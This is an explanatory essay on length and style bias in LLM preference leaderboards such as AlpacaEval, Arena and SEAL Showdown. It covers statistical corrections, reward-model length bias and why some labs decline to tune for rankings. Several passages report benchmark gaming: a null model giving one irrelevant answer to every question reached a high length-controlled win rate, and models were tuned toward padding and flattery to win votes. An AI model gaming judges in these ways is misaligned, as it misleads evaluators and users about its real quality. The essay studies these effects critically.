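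The correction moved many models, but ChatGPT-4o kept first place. GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model that had seemed surprisingly good, fell from sixth to 11th, and xAI's Grok-2 mini fell from sixth to 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first.

Arena estimates one set of style coefficients from everybody's votes, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient for each model. A developer should therefore find it much harder to distort Arena's correction by shortening its model's answers. But Arena's method assumes that length helps every model equally. If one model's extra paragraphs are useful and another's are padding, both models still lose the same credit for the added length.

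LMSYS also ran the regression without length, and the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so when length is left out, the coefficient for lists includes some of the effect of length.

Length could get credit that belongs to quality in the same way. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where explaining each step makes an answer both longer and better. The regression doesn't measure the quality of each answer, so it may attribute some of that improvement to length and remove it. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials to separate the effects of length and quality. For example, a site could show the same answer with and without headings to different voters, and any difference in the votes would be due to the headings.

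### Why agreement with Arena proves less than it seems to

Arena's results also affect how much weight to give the 0.98 correlation between AlpacaEval and Arena. Dubois and colleagues measured it in spring 2024, several months before Arena introduced style control, so they were comparing AlpacaEval's length-corrected ranking with an uncorrected Arena ranking. LMSYS later found that length clearly influenced Arena's votes.

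Correcting AlpacaEval for length moved its ranking closer to Arena's, which suggests that AlpacaEval's judge favoured long answers more strongly than Arena's voters did. If both had favoured them equally, correcting only one ranking should have pushed the two apart. The correction brought AlpacaEval closer to ordinary human taste, which is useful. But any bias that the judge and the voters still shared would also have raised the correlation, so a correlation of 0.98 isn't evidence that either ranking measures quality well.

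### How Arena's correction has changed since 2024

Style control is still part of Arena. In 2025, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reported that the style coefficients had been fairly stable over time. The company has also published its ranking code, which Arena says includes the extension behind the style-controlled leaderboard. A dataset of style-controlled text rankings is still public. In *Text style control is out of sync*, the user andreferretti pointed out that the dataset was missing Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model from May 2026, and a maintainer added it by hand.

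The correction doesn't work equally well for every kind of request. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the company went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model for its search leaderboard, because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. Readers of a search answer may care more about sources than about headings, for instance. A correction that works for one kind of request may need new estimates for another.

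New ways of collecting votes can also bring new biases. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-to-one chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. The votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. When Arena began counting these votes in May, it added a term for each bias to the regression. This is the kind of correction supporters have in mind, because Arena looked for bias, measured it and adjusted the scores before the votes affected the ranking.

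### Scale AI's leaderboard and the effect of waiting

Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI systems, built similar corrections into its leaderboard, SEAL Showdown, from the start. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) explains that the votes come from people who already use the company's chat application. The application occasionally offers users a comparison between the model they are talking to and another one. Users can decline only before seeing the answers, so that nobody skips a comparison because of what the answers look like.

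Longer answers won far more often in the raw votes. The answer on the left won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. These figures don't show how much of the gap was caused by length itself, because the models that write long answers may also be better.

Showdown's regression adjusts for answer length, Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold text) and loading time. Without adjustment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first and GPT-5 Chat second. With all three adjustments, GPT-5 Chat ranked first and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote some of the longest answers, ranked fourth.

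Adjusting only for Markdown moved OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth. Through OpenAI's API, o3 often returns plain text, which Scale AI had shown to voters unchanged. The correction removed a disadvantage that came more from how OpenAI served the model than from the content of its answers.

More strangely, people tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but warns that the regression may be missing some other cause. An obvious candidate is that some models think for longer before they answer. If this makes their answers better, adjusting for loading time also removes part of the improvement from their scores. When loading time was the only adjustment, Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from second place to seventh.

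In November 2025, Scale AI reported that GPT-5 ranked lower when it put more effort into reasoning, both with and without style control, although other benchmarks suggested the opposite order. Perhaps people don't need much reasoning for everyday chat, or perhaps they don't notice when it has improved an answer. Adjusting for length and formatting can't show which explanation is right.

Showdown also has rules to limit cheating. Each verified user can have only one account. Scale AI promises not to give outside parties the votes behind the ranking, and it waits at least 60 days before sharing data from a similar source. These limits on sharing make it harder for a developer to train a model to suit the tastes of Showdown's users, which a statistical correction can't prevent.

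### Is equal length the right comparison?

All the corrections for length rest on the idea that a fair comparison is between answers of the same length. Dubois and colleagues call this a simplifying assumption. But users get the answers a model actually writes, and the right length depends on the question.

Suppose someone asks which documents they need for a passport application, and one model lists all six while another lists only three. The longer answer is better because it includes the other three documents, but a correction for length may take away some of the credit for them. Now suppose someone asks whether a shop is open on Sundays, and a model writes 400 words. That answer is too long, but a score that estimates how it would rate at a normal length may not penalise it for that.

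An ideal correction would remove the reward for padding and keep the reward for useful detail. A word count can't separate the two, but the corrected score is still useful as a check. If a model does well on the raw ranking and badly on the corrected one, its position depends heavily on length, and a reader can look at some of its answers to see whether the length is justified. This is a good reason to publish both scores, as Arena did when it introduced style control.

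### Biases that nobody has listed yet

Dubois and colleagues point out that their method could correct for other biases, such as judge models' tendency to favour their own answers, by adding terms to the regression. In a small check, Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5% against GPT-4 Turbo, while GPT-4 Turbo gave it 32.7%. But all three judges ranked the same five models in the same order. This supports the case for correction, because it suggests that some biases can be large enough to measure without changing the ranking much.

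Other features are harder to count. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* notes that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones, and extends style control to the number of emojis and how positive or negative an answer sounds. Earlier style control adjusted for headings and lists but not for these features, so a model could still gain from a cheerful tone. Arena also acknowledges that positive answers may be better on average, a problem that also arises with length.

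The maintainers of a leaderboard can correct for a feature only after they notice it, and by then models may already have gained higher scores from it. Preference tuning makes this more likely because it rewards whatever the judge prefers, including features that nobody has identified. After a correction removes the advantage of headings, tuning can still raise a model's score through a confident tone, flattery or something less obvious.

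The most important omission from these regressions is a term for whether an answer is true. Adding one would require checking the facts, which is the expensive work that preference benchmarks avoid. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, 2025) found that judge models put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety, and that their preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge or instruction following. If two answers have the same length and format, but one contains an invented date that the judge doesn't notice, a correction for style won't penalise the error.

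Correcting for length also does not stop people from deliberately manipulating the judge. Researchers showed that a model that gave the same irrelevant answer to every question could reach a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%.

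## Why some developers decline to tune for leaderboards

A developer that distrusts preference benchmarks can stop trying to score well on them and put the effort into something else. Developers and critics give four main reasons to do this. The benchmark's questions may differ from what customers ask, voters may reward false answers, improving a model's rank takes up researchers' time, and a lab learns little from a rank about the technical idea it is trying to test. But few labs have themselves said that they decline to tune for these rankings, and some of the loudest critics have competed on leaderboards or sell an alternative.

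### Four things that people call declining

People use the word for at least four different decisions:

- A developer doesn't submit its model to the leaderboard.
- It submits a model that it hasn't tuned for the test, and accepts the rank that results.
- It competes, does well and then gives up the effort.
- It relies on private tests, or on data from its own product, to decide which version of a model is best.

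It is hard for a developer to keep a model off leaderboards, because anyone can download an open model and run AlpacaEval on it, and Arena sometimes adds models itself. Willison (2025), for example, quotes Arena's announcement that it was adding the public version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

Developers control whether they tune for a leaderboard, but when they say they haven't, outsiders largely have to take their word for it. Outsiders can see whether a model appears in a ranking, but they usually can't see which reward model its developer used or how many versions the developer compared before choosing one.

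### How Snorkel AI climbed AlpacaEval and then asked for a correction

Snorkel AI, which sells tools for preparing training data, is the best-documented case of a company giving up a successful effort to climb a leaderboard. In January 2024 it entered a small open model on AlpacaEval, where only GPT-4, the baseline, ranked higher, according to the company's *How Snorkel topped the AlpacaEval leaderboard (and why we're not there anymore)* (2024). The model beat its nearest competitor by more than seven points and kept its place for over a month.

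Snorkel started from a 7-billion-parameter model made by Mistral. It didn't pay people to compare answers. Instead, it used PairRM, a reward model from the research institute Ai2, in a loop:

1. The language model wrote several answers to each prompt in a public dataset called UltraFeedback.
2. PairRM ranked the answers.
3. Snorkel kept the highest-ranked answer as the "accepted" one and the lowest-ranked as the "rejected" one.
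4. It used DPO to make the model more likely to write answers like the accepted ones, and then repeated the process with the model's new answers.

The training loop could reinforce any habit that PairRM scored highly, even one nobody had planned. Snorkel saw this as an advantage. If a model happened to start thanking users and they appreciated it, training could strengthen the habit.

The same thing can happen with length. Suppose the model writes answers of 150, 200 and 260 words that are equally good. A reward model that favours longer answers will tend to accept the longest and reject the shortest, so the model's next answers will probably be longer. Both PairRM and AlpacaEval's judge favoured longer answers. Snorkel's model learned to write longer answers, which raised its score on the benchmark.

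PairRM also raised the model's score during the test itself. LLM Reference's directory entry *Snorkel Mistral PairRM* lists a score of 30.22 when the model wrote one answer to each question, and 34.86 when it wrote 16 and PairRM picked the best. Choosing among answers therefore accounted for about 4.6 points of the leading score, but generating 16 answers each time would make an ordinary chatbot much more expensive to run.

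Snorkel noticed the length bias and asked AlpacaEval's maintainers to adjust scores for it. The adjustment cut the score of Snorkel's own model from 34.9 to 30.0. By April 9, 2024, the model had fallen to 12th place. Snorkel attributed most of the fall to the adjustment and part of it to newer and better models.

A score of 30.0 was still high for such a small model. Before the correction, Snorkel's model scored more than twice as high as the version of GPT-4 that wrote unusually short answers, and afterwards the two were almost level. GPT-4 was far stronger on most other tests of the time, so length probably wasn't the only thing that raised Snorkel's score. Choosing among 16 answers helped, and the judge may have rewarded other features that PairRM also scored highly.

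Snorkel said it "likely won't use" the PairRM reward model for its customers. Its main reason was that PairRM reflects the tastes of a general audience, while a business needs answers that its own experts would approve. For example, a bank's chatbot must never give anything that resembles personal financial advice. A general reward model might score a detailed investment plan higher than a polite refusal, although the bank would consider the plan a serious failure.

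Snorkel's behaviour is more convincing than a promise not to compete, because the company asked for a change that made its own model look worse. But by then it had spent more than a month near the top, and it still used the result to advertise its methods. It also still supports benchmarks, and in October 2026 it announced a tenfold increase in its grants for open ones, to $30 million.

### When the benchmark's users are not the product's users

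Snorkel's bank example is one version of a wider argument that leaderboards test models on the wrong job. In *Mark Zuckerberg*, a 2025 podcast interview, Patel pointed out that Llama 4 Maverick was only 35th on Arena. Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, replied with the same argument about a product for the general public.

Zuckerberg replied that the questions on sites like Arena often differ from what ordinary people do in a product such as Meta's assistant, Meta AI. He said that trying too hard to optimise for them "has led us astray" and hadn't produced the highest quality, the most use or the best feedback in Meta AI. He said Meta now preferred to judge models by what its users said they wanted and how those users behaved.

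Speed is one difference between the two settings. Zuckerberg said that people using a consumer product don't want to wait half a minute for an answer, so a generally good answer in half a second can be the better choice. A ranking based only on which finished answer people prefer gives no credit for that. (On Scale AI's leaderboard, voters even tended to prefer answers that took longer to load.)

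A model for a narrow task has even less in common with a general chatbot. A company that wants to copy dates and amounts from invoices, for example, gains nothing from a model's ability to tell stories. AI Engineer (2026), in its notes on a talk by Maxime Labonne of the model developer Liquid AI, describes a small model, with 350 million parameters, for which the company prioritised data extraction and tool use over leading in programming or mathematics. Labonne advises choosing the capabilities that users need instead of aiming for average performance everywhere.

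A developer who ignores such differences can end up doing what critics call benchmaxxing. *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* (Heiner, 2026) uses the word for training towards success on benchmarks in ways that diverge from what users care about. The model's score goes up, but its users notice no improvement.

Zuckerberg is an awkward advocate for not tuning to leaderboards, though. He said it had been "relatively easy" for Meta's team to tune a version of Maverick that could rank near the top, and that the released version had no such tuning. But Meta had submitted a different, experimental version to Arena, which Arena later described as customised "to optimize for human preference", and Zuckerberg's criticism came after the released version had done badly. The criticism may still be right, and his remark about how easy the tuning was is useful evidence because it concerns his own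 company's work.

In Frontier Systems' podcast episode *Anastasios Angelopoulos of Arena*, Arena's chief executive argues that the way the site gets its questions makes it structurally impossible to game. But Meta's experience suggests that a team can still learn what voters like.

Angelopoulos has a better answer to the mismatch argument. Fixed benchmarks can't show what happens when millions of people use a model for their own work, and Arena's visitors use it for programming, creative writing and image editing. Even if these visitors aren't typical of Meta's users, their requests may be closer to ordinary use than exam questions are. Arena also publishes separate rankings for some kinds of request, so a developer can look for the one that best matches its product.

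Product data have their own problems. Zuckerberg described Meta's benchmark as "basically user value in Meta AI", and Patel objected that nobody can compare that with other companies' models. Zuckerberg answered that Meta might be able to run other models itself. That could help Meta choose between models, but outsiders would still have to trust Meta's comparison of its own model with its rivals'.

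Small developers may not have enough users to run such tests. Distinguishing a true win rate of 51% from 50% with the usual 95% confidence takes almost 10,000 comparisons, because the margin of error for n votes is roughly 0.98/√n. A company with Meta's audience can collect that many quickly, but for a start-up with a few hundred customers, a public site with millions of votes may be the only source of large-scale feedback.

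Tuning for usage can encourage some of the same faults as tuning for a leaderboard. If flattery makes people vote for an answer, it may also bring them back to the app. A developer that switches from tuning for Arena to tuning for time spent in its own product hasn't solved the problem of answers that please people without helping them.

### Quick appeal or lasting usefulness

Surge AI, which sells training data and expert ratings to AI companies, bases its case against tuning for leaderboards on that last problem. When it announced its own leaderboard, Antidote, it argued that every lab has to choose between two paths.

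A lab that treats AI as a way to hold people's attention tunes for the leaderboard and produces answers that impress at a glance. Flattery becomes useful because it keeps the conversation going. A lab can instead ignore the rankings and refuse to tune the amount of formatting. Its models contradict users who are wrong and answer in two sentences when two are enough. Surge accepts that such a lab may temporarily lose what it calls "a beauty pageant", but expects the lab to earn lasting trust.

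People usually vote on an answer before they have acted on it. Someone who asks whether their plan to open a café will work may prefer praise and a forecast with invented figures to a warning about the rent, and regret that preference after a year of losses. A developer that trains on many such votes may teach its model to flatter users more often.

In an earlier attack on Arena, Surge AI also argues that no later adjustment can turn careless votes into a careful evaluation. Correcting for length, for example, can't show which answer a careless voter would have chosen after reading both carefully.

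Surge has a commercial interest in this argument. If labs stop trusting free public votes, they have more reason to buy expert ratings, and Antidote competes directly with Arena. Surge says it isn't asking anyone to optimise blindly for its leaderboard, but developers could still advertise a high rank on Antidote, which gives them a reason to tune their models to its experts' tastes. That tuning might do less damage than tuning for casual visitors, because experts who check facts are harder to fool.

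A developer can pursue both user preference and accuracy. It can use preference data for tone and clarity, train separately against false statements, and reject any version of a model that gains votes but loses accuracy. For many requests the two goals do not conflict, since a clear and friendly explanation of how to change a tyre can also be correct.

Declining to tune for votes removes one incentive to write convincing falsehoods, but a developer still has to work on accuracy. Essential AI put only limited effort into the later stages of training its 2025 model, Rnj-1. Its documentation lists hallucinations and factual inaccuracies among the model's known limitations and explains that the company didn't optimise it for recalling facts.

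### What climbing costs researchers

Edwin Chen, Surge's chief executive, says that the pressure to climb leaderboards often comes from outside the research team. In the Lenny's Podcast episode *The 100-person AI lab that became Anthropic and Google's secret weapon*, he explains that business customers ask sales staff why they should buy a model that is only fifth on Arena, so the company wants a higher rank. He adds that researchers have told Surge they can get promoted only by raising the model's rank, even though they expect this to make it less accurate.

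This is second-hand evidence from a company that benefits when labs distrust Arena. The account on Lenny's Podcast doesn't include the names of the researchers or their employers, so readers can't tell how common the problem is. But it is plausible, because a manager can read a rank in a second, while a researcher may need pages to explain why removing a subtle source of errors matters.

It is unclear how much work it takes to climb a leaderboard. Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that raising scores is expensive, but Zuckerberg called the tuning of Maverick relatively easy, and Snorkel described its AlpacaEval model as a small research project. One possible explanation is that a lab can jump in rank once with little work but has to keep tuning to stay near the top, because competitors copy what works and release new models.

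Lambert also offers the best reply to the argument about time, writing that "hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard". (Hill-climbing means making repeated small changes that raise a score.) A lab that abandons a public benchmark still needs a way to tell whether its models are improving, and designing a good private test may take more skill than tuning for an existing one.

Surge says its raters can spend hours on a single response. If a careful comparison took one hour, a person working 40 hours a week would need about 20 weeks to make as many comparisons as AlpacaEval contains. Expert ratings may be worthwhile before a major release, but they are far too slow for routine checks during development.

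A lab can limit the waste without leaving the leaderboard. It could use the benchmark as a check without basing promotions on rank. Researchers would still learn if a new version did much worse with voters, but they would have less reason to spend weeks on headings and emojis.

### A rank is a poor test of a research idea

A leaderboard may distract labs that exist to develop a particular technical idea, even if its voters are careful and honest. A model's rank depends on its size, training data, tuning and style as well as on that idea, so the rank alone can't show how much the idea contributed.

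Suppose a lab trains two models that differ only in architecture, the basic design of the network. The new architecture improves the answers enough to add 20 points on Arena's Elo scale, but the new model's answers are also one standard deviation shorter. At the rate LMSYS measured in 2024, the shorter answers would lower its score by about 43 points. It would end up 23 points behind the old model and win only 47% of their comparisons, even though the new architecture had improved the answers. Style control could recover much of the difference, but only if it separated length from quality correctly.

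Liquid AI, for example, wants to show that language models can do without the transformer, the architecture behind most of them, and use less memory on long inputs. *Liquid Foundation Models*, the 2024 announcement of its first models, reports scores on RULER, a test of how well a model handles long texts. With inputs of 32,000 tokens, Liquid's 3-billion-parameter model scored 89.5, while Meta's Llama 3.2, a transformer of about the same size, scored 74.1. AlpacaEval's instructions are too short for even a perfect judge to detect this advantage.

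In the same announcement, Liquid said it had not yet applied preference-tuning methods extensively. It listed this among the things its models were not good at, next to counting the r's in "strawberry", so it was admitting a gap rather than declining to tune for preferences. Liquid later filled that gap. By 2026, Labonne was describing a form of DPO as a standard stage of training that broadly improved the quality of answers. Liquid's version adjusts for length, so that an answer doesn't gain just from being longer.

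Essential AI comes closer to saying outright that it declines. It says it "deliberately kept post-training limited", referring to the training that follows once a model has learned to predict text. It trained Rnj-1 on roughly 8.9 trillion tokens and used only 150 billion of them, or 1.7%, for post-training, in which the model learned from example answers. The documentation mentions no preference tuning. The Decoder's *Transformer co-creator Vaswani unveils high-performance Rnj-1 coding model* also reports that the company prioritised better pre-training, the long first stage, over methods such as reinforcement learning.

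Essential AI's stated reason is that other people should be able to specialise the model for their own purposes. To show how much they could still improve it, the company had the model attempt hard programming and mathematics problems eight times each, and measured how often at least one answer was right among one, two, four or eight attempts. If a model rarely solves a problem on its first try but often does within eight, it may already have most of the ability it needs, and further training could make it more reliable. A voter who sees only one answer would mark the same model down for failing.

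Essential AI competes openly on other tests and doesn't present this as a protest against leaderboards. It advertises a score of 20.8% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real programming faults. The Decoder reports that Qwen 3, a model of similar size, scored 4.5% in Essential AI's own testing. Essential AI reasonably chose tests that suit its thesis, but a lab that always chooses its own tests can also avoid those it would do badly on.

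The best objection to this argument is that a preference benchmark can test an idea if researchers keep everything else the same. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025) does roughly this for a new tuning method. It applies the method to two families of small models and compares the results with those of other methods on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which it describes as widely used. It also reports answer lengths and both raw and length-controlled win rates, so readers can see whether a gain comes with longer text. A lab studying preference tuning itself would lose the easiest way to compare its work with everyone else's if it ignored these benchmarks.

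Snorkel also used AlpacaEval this way, and concluded that its project had proved that a reward model and DPO in a loop could produce high-performing models. The length bias weakened that evidence, but most of the score remained after correcting for length.

Even a lab with an unusual architecture eventually has to satisfy users. Liquid AI says that work on architecture "cannot happen in a vacuum" and that it wants to build useful, competitive models. If people consistently dislike the answers of a model that does well on technical tests, its developer needs to find out why.

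### Labs that only seem to have declined

Critics of leaderboards often cite Anthropic, the developer of Claude, as a company that has resisted them, but the evidence is mostly second-hand. On Lenny's Podcast, Chen named Anthropic when asked which lab was doing better, and praised its "very principled view" of what it does and doesn't care about. But his company, Surge, works for Anthropic, as the episode's title shows. Zuckerberg said that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a great model that wasn't near the top of Arena. That ranking is consistent with either a decision not to tune for votes or a failed attempt to win them.

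*Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code*, an outside analysis from Interconnects, describes Claude 4's gains on standard benchmarks as minor. It argues that honesty could help Anthropic with business customers at a time when other chatbots were becoming more flattering. This suggests a commercial reason to put less weight on users' immediate approval, but it doesn't establish what Anthropic trained its models to do.

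The closest thing to a first-hand statement is a remark by Dianne Na Penn of Anthropic in an article by The Information about Claude playing Pokémon. Penn said that benchmarks "don't really tell the full story" of a model's quality, and compared them with judging people by a school exam. She was talking about benchmarks in general, and did not say in this remark whether Anthropic tunes for Arena. According to the article, the company still routinely runs traditional tests.

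Nous Research, a developer of open models, says it wanted its Hermes 4 models to be creative, interesting to talk to and free of censorship. These aims do not mean that it declined to tune for leaderboards, and people judge whether a model is interesting by talking to it, much as they do on Arena. Nous did publish detailed evaluations with the underlying text, so readers can examine more than the scores.

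Ai2 has not declined to tune for leaderboards. It still reports AlpacaEval results for its open Olmo models, although a lab devoted to open research has less need than most to impress customers. So a strong research agenda doesn't by itself lead a lab to abandon preference benchmarks.

### What outsiders lose when a lab abstains

A lab that stays off the leaderboards for good reasons looks much like a lab with a weak model. Both can say that rankings are misleading and that their own tests show excellent results. Customers may assume the model is weak, because a company with a likely winner would usually want to show it. This puts pressure on even those labs that sincerely reject the ranking to take part.

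Outsiders also lose a common way to compare models. Interconnects' *On Nous Hermes 3 and classifying a "frontier model"* noted in 2024 that Arena rankings had until recently determined which models counted as frontier models, though trust in Arena had already peaked. The Next Web (2026) reports that developers and labs still refer to the ranking before releases and product decisions. If every company relied on private tests, a hospital or school choosing a model would have to compare sellers' claims based on different tests.

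A developer can avoid most of this loss by submitting a model without tuning it for the test. Outsiders can still compare the model with its rivals, and the developer doesn't have to distort it to please voters. But the model ranks lower, and people are quick to treat a low rank as a sign of failure, as Patel's question about Maverick's 35th place shows.

A developer can make its refusal to tune for leaderboards more believable by letting others test its model. If the weights are open, anyone can run the benchmarks the developer left out. A company with a closed model could still let independent researchers test it and publish what they find. It could also name the tests it cares about before training and then report all the results. That would make it much harder for the company to dismiss a ranking only after doing badly on it.

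## Do longer answers win because they are better?

The case for competing on preference leaderboards depends on longer answers winning because they contain more of what people want to know. Critics argue that judges use length as a shortcut and reward padding. Both explanations can be true. A longer answer about removing a wine stain might add a useful warning about hot water, or it might just repeat the question and end with a summary. Recent tests suggest that judges usually recognise a more complete answer, but that some also favour one that is merely longer.

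### What AlpacaEval's raters preferred

According to AlpacaEval's documentation, its human raters chose the longer of two answers 64% of the time, and its GPT-4 judge 68%. These figures cover only pairs whose lengths differed by more than 30 characters. Thirty characters is about five words, so the difference would have been hard to see in some pairs.

The judge therefore chose the longer answer only slightly more often than the people it was meant to imitate. Some other judges chose it far more often. Llama 3 70B, for example, did so 79% of the time. The maintainers recommend using a judge that chooses the longer answer less than about 70% of the time.

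Always picking the longer answer matched the majority of the raters 62.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a single human rater. Random guessing would match 50% of the time, so choosing by length alone achieves more than three-quarters of a single rater's improvement over chance.

Picking the longer answer may often match the raters' choices because better answers tend to be longer. Or the raters may have skimmed both answers and picked the one that looked more thorough. We can't tell which from the preference data, because a vote doesn't show whether the chosen answer was more complete. The maintainers suspect that the raters were biased. But the raters can't have gone by length alone, because when the same rule was used to rank nine models, the ranking was very different from theirs.

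### Why a shared bias still causes trouble

AlpacaEval at first did not correct for its judge model's preference for longer answers, because people shared it. This is reasonable as long as nobody is trying to exploit that preference.

Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. Two equally good models compete, and each writes the longer answer to half the questions. Both win 50% of the comparisons, so the bias doesn't distort the ranking. If one developer then trains its model to write the longer answer every time, that model's win rate rises to 60%, even though its answers are no better than before.

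Dubois and colleagues think that AI systems exploited the automated judge's biases in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people. The human test by Hu and colleagues casts some doubt on this. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote detailed answers instead of concise ones, its win rate against the ordinary baseline rose by about 51 percentage points with people and 50 with the automated judge. So a developer could probably have gained votes from these people by asking its model for more detail.

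### Is it the length or the information?

Hu and colleagues offer an explanation in which length itself earns nothing. They split the quality of an answer into two parts:

Q_e(z|x) ∝ D_e(z|x) + H_e(z|x)

Here z is the answer, x is the instruction and e is the judge. D is desirability, the probability that the judge will accept the answer. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of offensive language, but not on length. H is information mass, the amount of information in the answer. Hu and colleagues measure it as conditional entropy, which is roughly the amount of information a reader couldn't have predicted from the question. Longer answers usually contain more information.

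One experiment changed the desirability of answers while keeping their information roughly constant. The simplest version compared GPT-4 Turbo's answer with three copies of it pasted together. The tripled answer's win rate against the original fell below 50%, whereas a judge that rewarded length alone would have preferred it.

The researchers also told the model to write answers that were biased, contradictory, illogical, offensive or full of trivia and tangents. All of these did much worse than the normal answers. Instructions to be relevant or logical raised the win rate. The result for trivia and tangents means that this judge marks down obvious padding, but the padding in ordinary chatbot answers is usually less obvious, such as an extra caveat or a closing summary.

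Another experiment varied the amount of information in the answers but kept desirability the same. Detailed answers beat normal ones, which beat concise ones. Hu and colleagues then combined the two ideas in one prompt that asked for relevant, logical and detailed answers. It raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate on AlpacaEval from 50% to 70.2%, and GPT-3.5's average win rate over six sets of questions from 13.9% to 37.4%. The prompt may well have produced more useful answers, but the results also show that a model's win rate can rise this much without any change to the model.

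The five sets of baseline answers that GPT-4 Turbo wrote for AdapAlpaca allow a further check:

| Average words | Information mass | Win rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 146 | 364 | 20.7% |
| 355 | 414 | 47.3% |
| 541 | 435 | 62.6% |
| 708 | 447 | 71.2% |
| 913 | 456 | 67.0% |

The longest answers have more than six times as many words as the shortest but only about 26% more information. Each extra 100 words adds about 13 points to the win rate between the first two rows, then about 8 and 5 points over the next two steps. The gain per unit of information is steadier, at between 0.5 and 0.75 points, which fits the idea that the judge rewards information rather than words. But in the last row, the information rises and the win rate falls. Lower desirability could explain this exception if very long answers are less consistent.

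This is good evidence against a crude preference for length, but it doesn't show that the judge rewards the right things. Entropy measures how unpredictable a text is, and an unpredictable detail can be useless to the person who asked. Desirability also depends on what the judge accepts, so a detail that the judge doesn't recognise as invented would add information without lowering desirability.

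The result also depends on how capable the judge is. When Hu and colleagues repeated the tests with Llama 3 8B as the judge, the answers pasted three times did much better. Llama 3 70B gave results like GPT-4 Turbo's.

### How length gets into reward models

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) studied how answer length was related to preference labels. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises early work as showing that ordinary reward models could learn to score longer answers higher even when the extra text didn't make them more helpful.

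In 14 widely used preference datasets, Hu and colleagues found that the preferred answers were generally longer than the rejected ones. They also had ten reward models score concise, normal and detailed answers from GPT-4 Turbo. Each model's average score was highest for the detailed answers and lowest for the concise ones. The detailed answers may have been better, so these scores don't prove bias.

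A mathematics problem makes a cleaner test, because a correct solution stays correct when somebody makes it longer. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, took school mathematics problems and collected three solutions to each: a correct one, a wrong one of similar length, and the correct one again in a much wordier version. The wordy solutions averaged 477 words, compared with 171 for the ordinary correct ones. The researchers then checked how often five reward models scored the correct solution above the wrong one. An unbiased model should do equally well with both correct versions. Here are the results for three of them:

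| Reward model | Ordinary correct solution | Wordy correct solution |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeBERTa, an older model | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork, based on Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Ai2, based on Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The older model couldn't tell correct solutions from wrong ones when they were of similar length. It seemed accurate when the correct solution was much longer, but only because it scored long solutions higher. The two newer models scored short solutions higher. Their developers had trained them on data chosen to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far. A reward model shouldn't score a wrong answer higher because it is shorter, even if a reader might fairly dislike a 477-word solution to a school problem.

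Fein and colleagues also tried to remove length from the reward models directly. They averaged each model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) for wordy solutions and for ordinary ones. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, p, that stands for wordiness. If h is the model's activation for a new answer, the corrected activation is:

h′ = h − (p · h)p

This removes the part of h that lies along p. If length were a good guide to quality, removing that part should have made the reward models much less accurate. Their average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Their accuracy at picking the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. So the models' sensitivity to length seems to contribute little to their accuracy, though the method removes only the part of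 that sensitivity that a single direction can capture.

Language models trained with reward models pick up the preference for longer answers. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that a standard training method doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. The researchers' own method, which adjusts the reward to discourage needless length, raised the model's score from 77.2 to 92.8 while keeping answers almost the same length, at 1,178 tokens. They describe this improvement as comparable to or larger than the standard method's.

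In this case, the gain didn't require the extra thousand or so tokens. The answers did get longer early in training, but they became shorter once the score had levelled off. Perhaps the model first learned to add useful content and then to convey it more briefly.

### Tests that change one feature at a time

Ordinary answers differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference a judge is responding to. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time. They tested length, structure (such as lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. Because rewriting can change an answer in other ways, they had the model rewrite the exaggerated version back to normal and compared the two rewrites, so that any side effects of rewriting appeared in both.

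Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority view with the choices of four reward models and three judge models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The models chose the longer version about 60% of the time. Across all five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The judge models' choices differed most from the human majority on length and vagueness.

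Averaged over the five features, the correlation between a feature's presence and the choice of answer was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. People were slightly less likely to choose answers in which these features stood out, while the reward model was clearly more likely to choose them. However, the average covers features other than length, and the long versions weren't always pure padding. In the published example, the long version of a short sentence about the benefits of exercise adds a daily duration and the name of a stress hormone, which some readers might want to know.

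Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tried to separate padding from completeness more directly. The test used two sets of answers:

- **Padded pairs.** In 50 pairs, one answer was an expansion of the other, about 2.8 times as long, with more elaboration but no new facts. A fair judge should call these a tie.
- **Truncated pairs.** In 25 pairs, one answer was complete and the other stopped after about 40% of the text. A fair judge should prefer the longer one.

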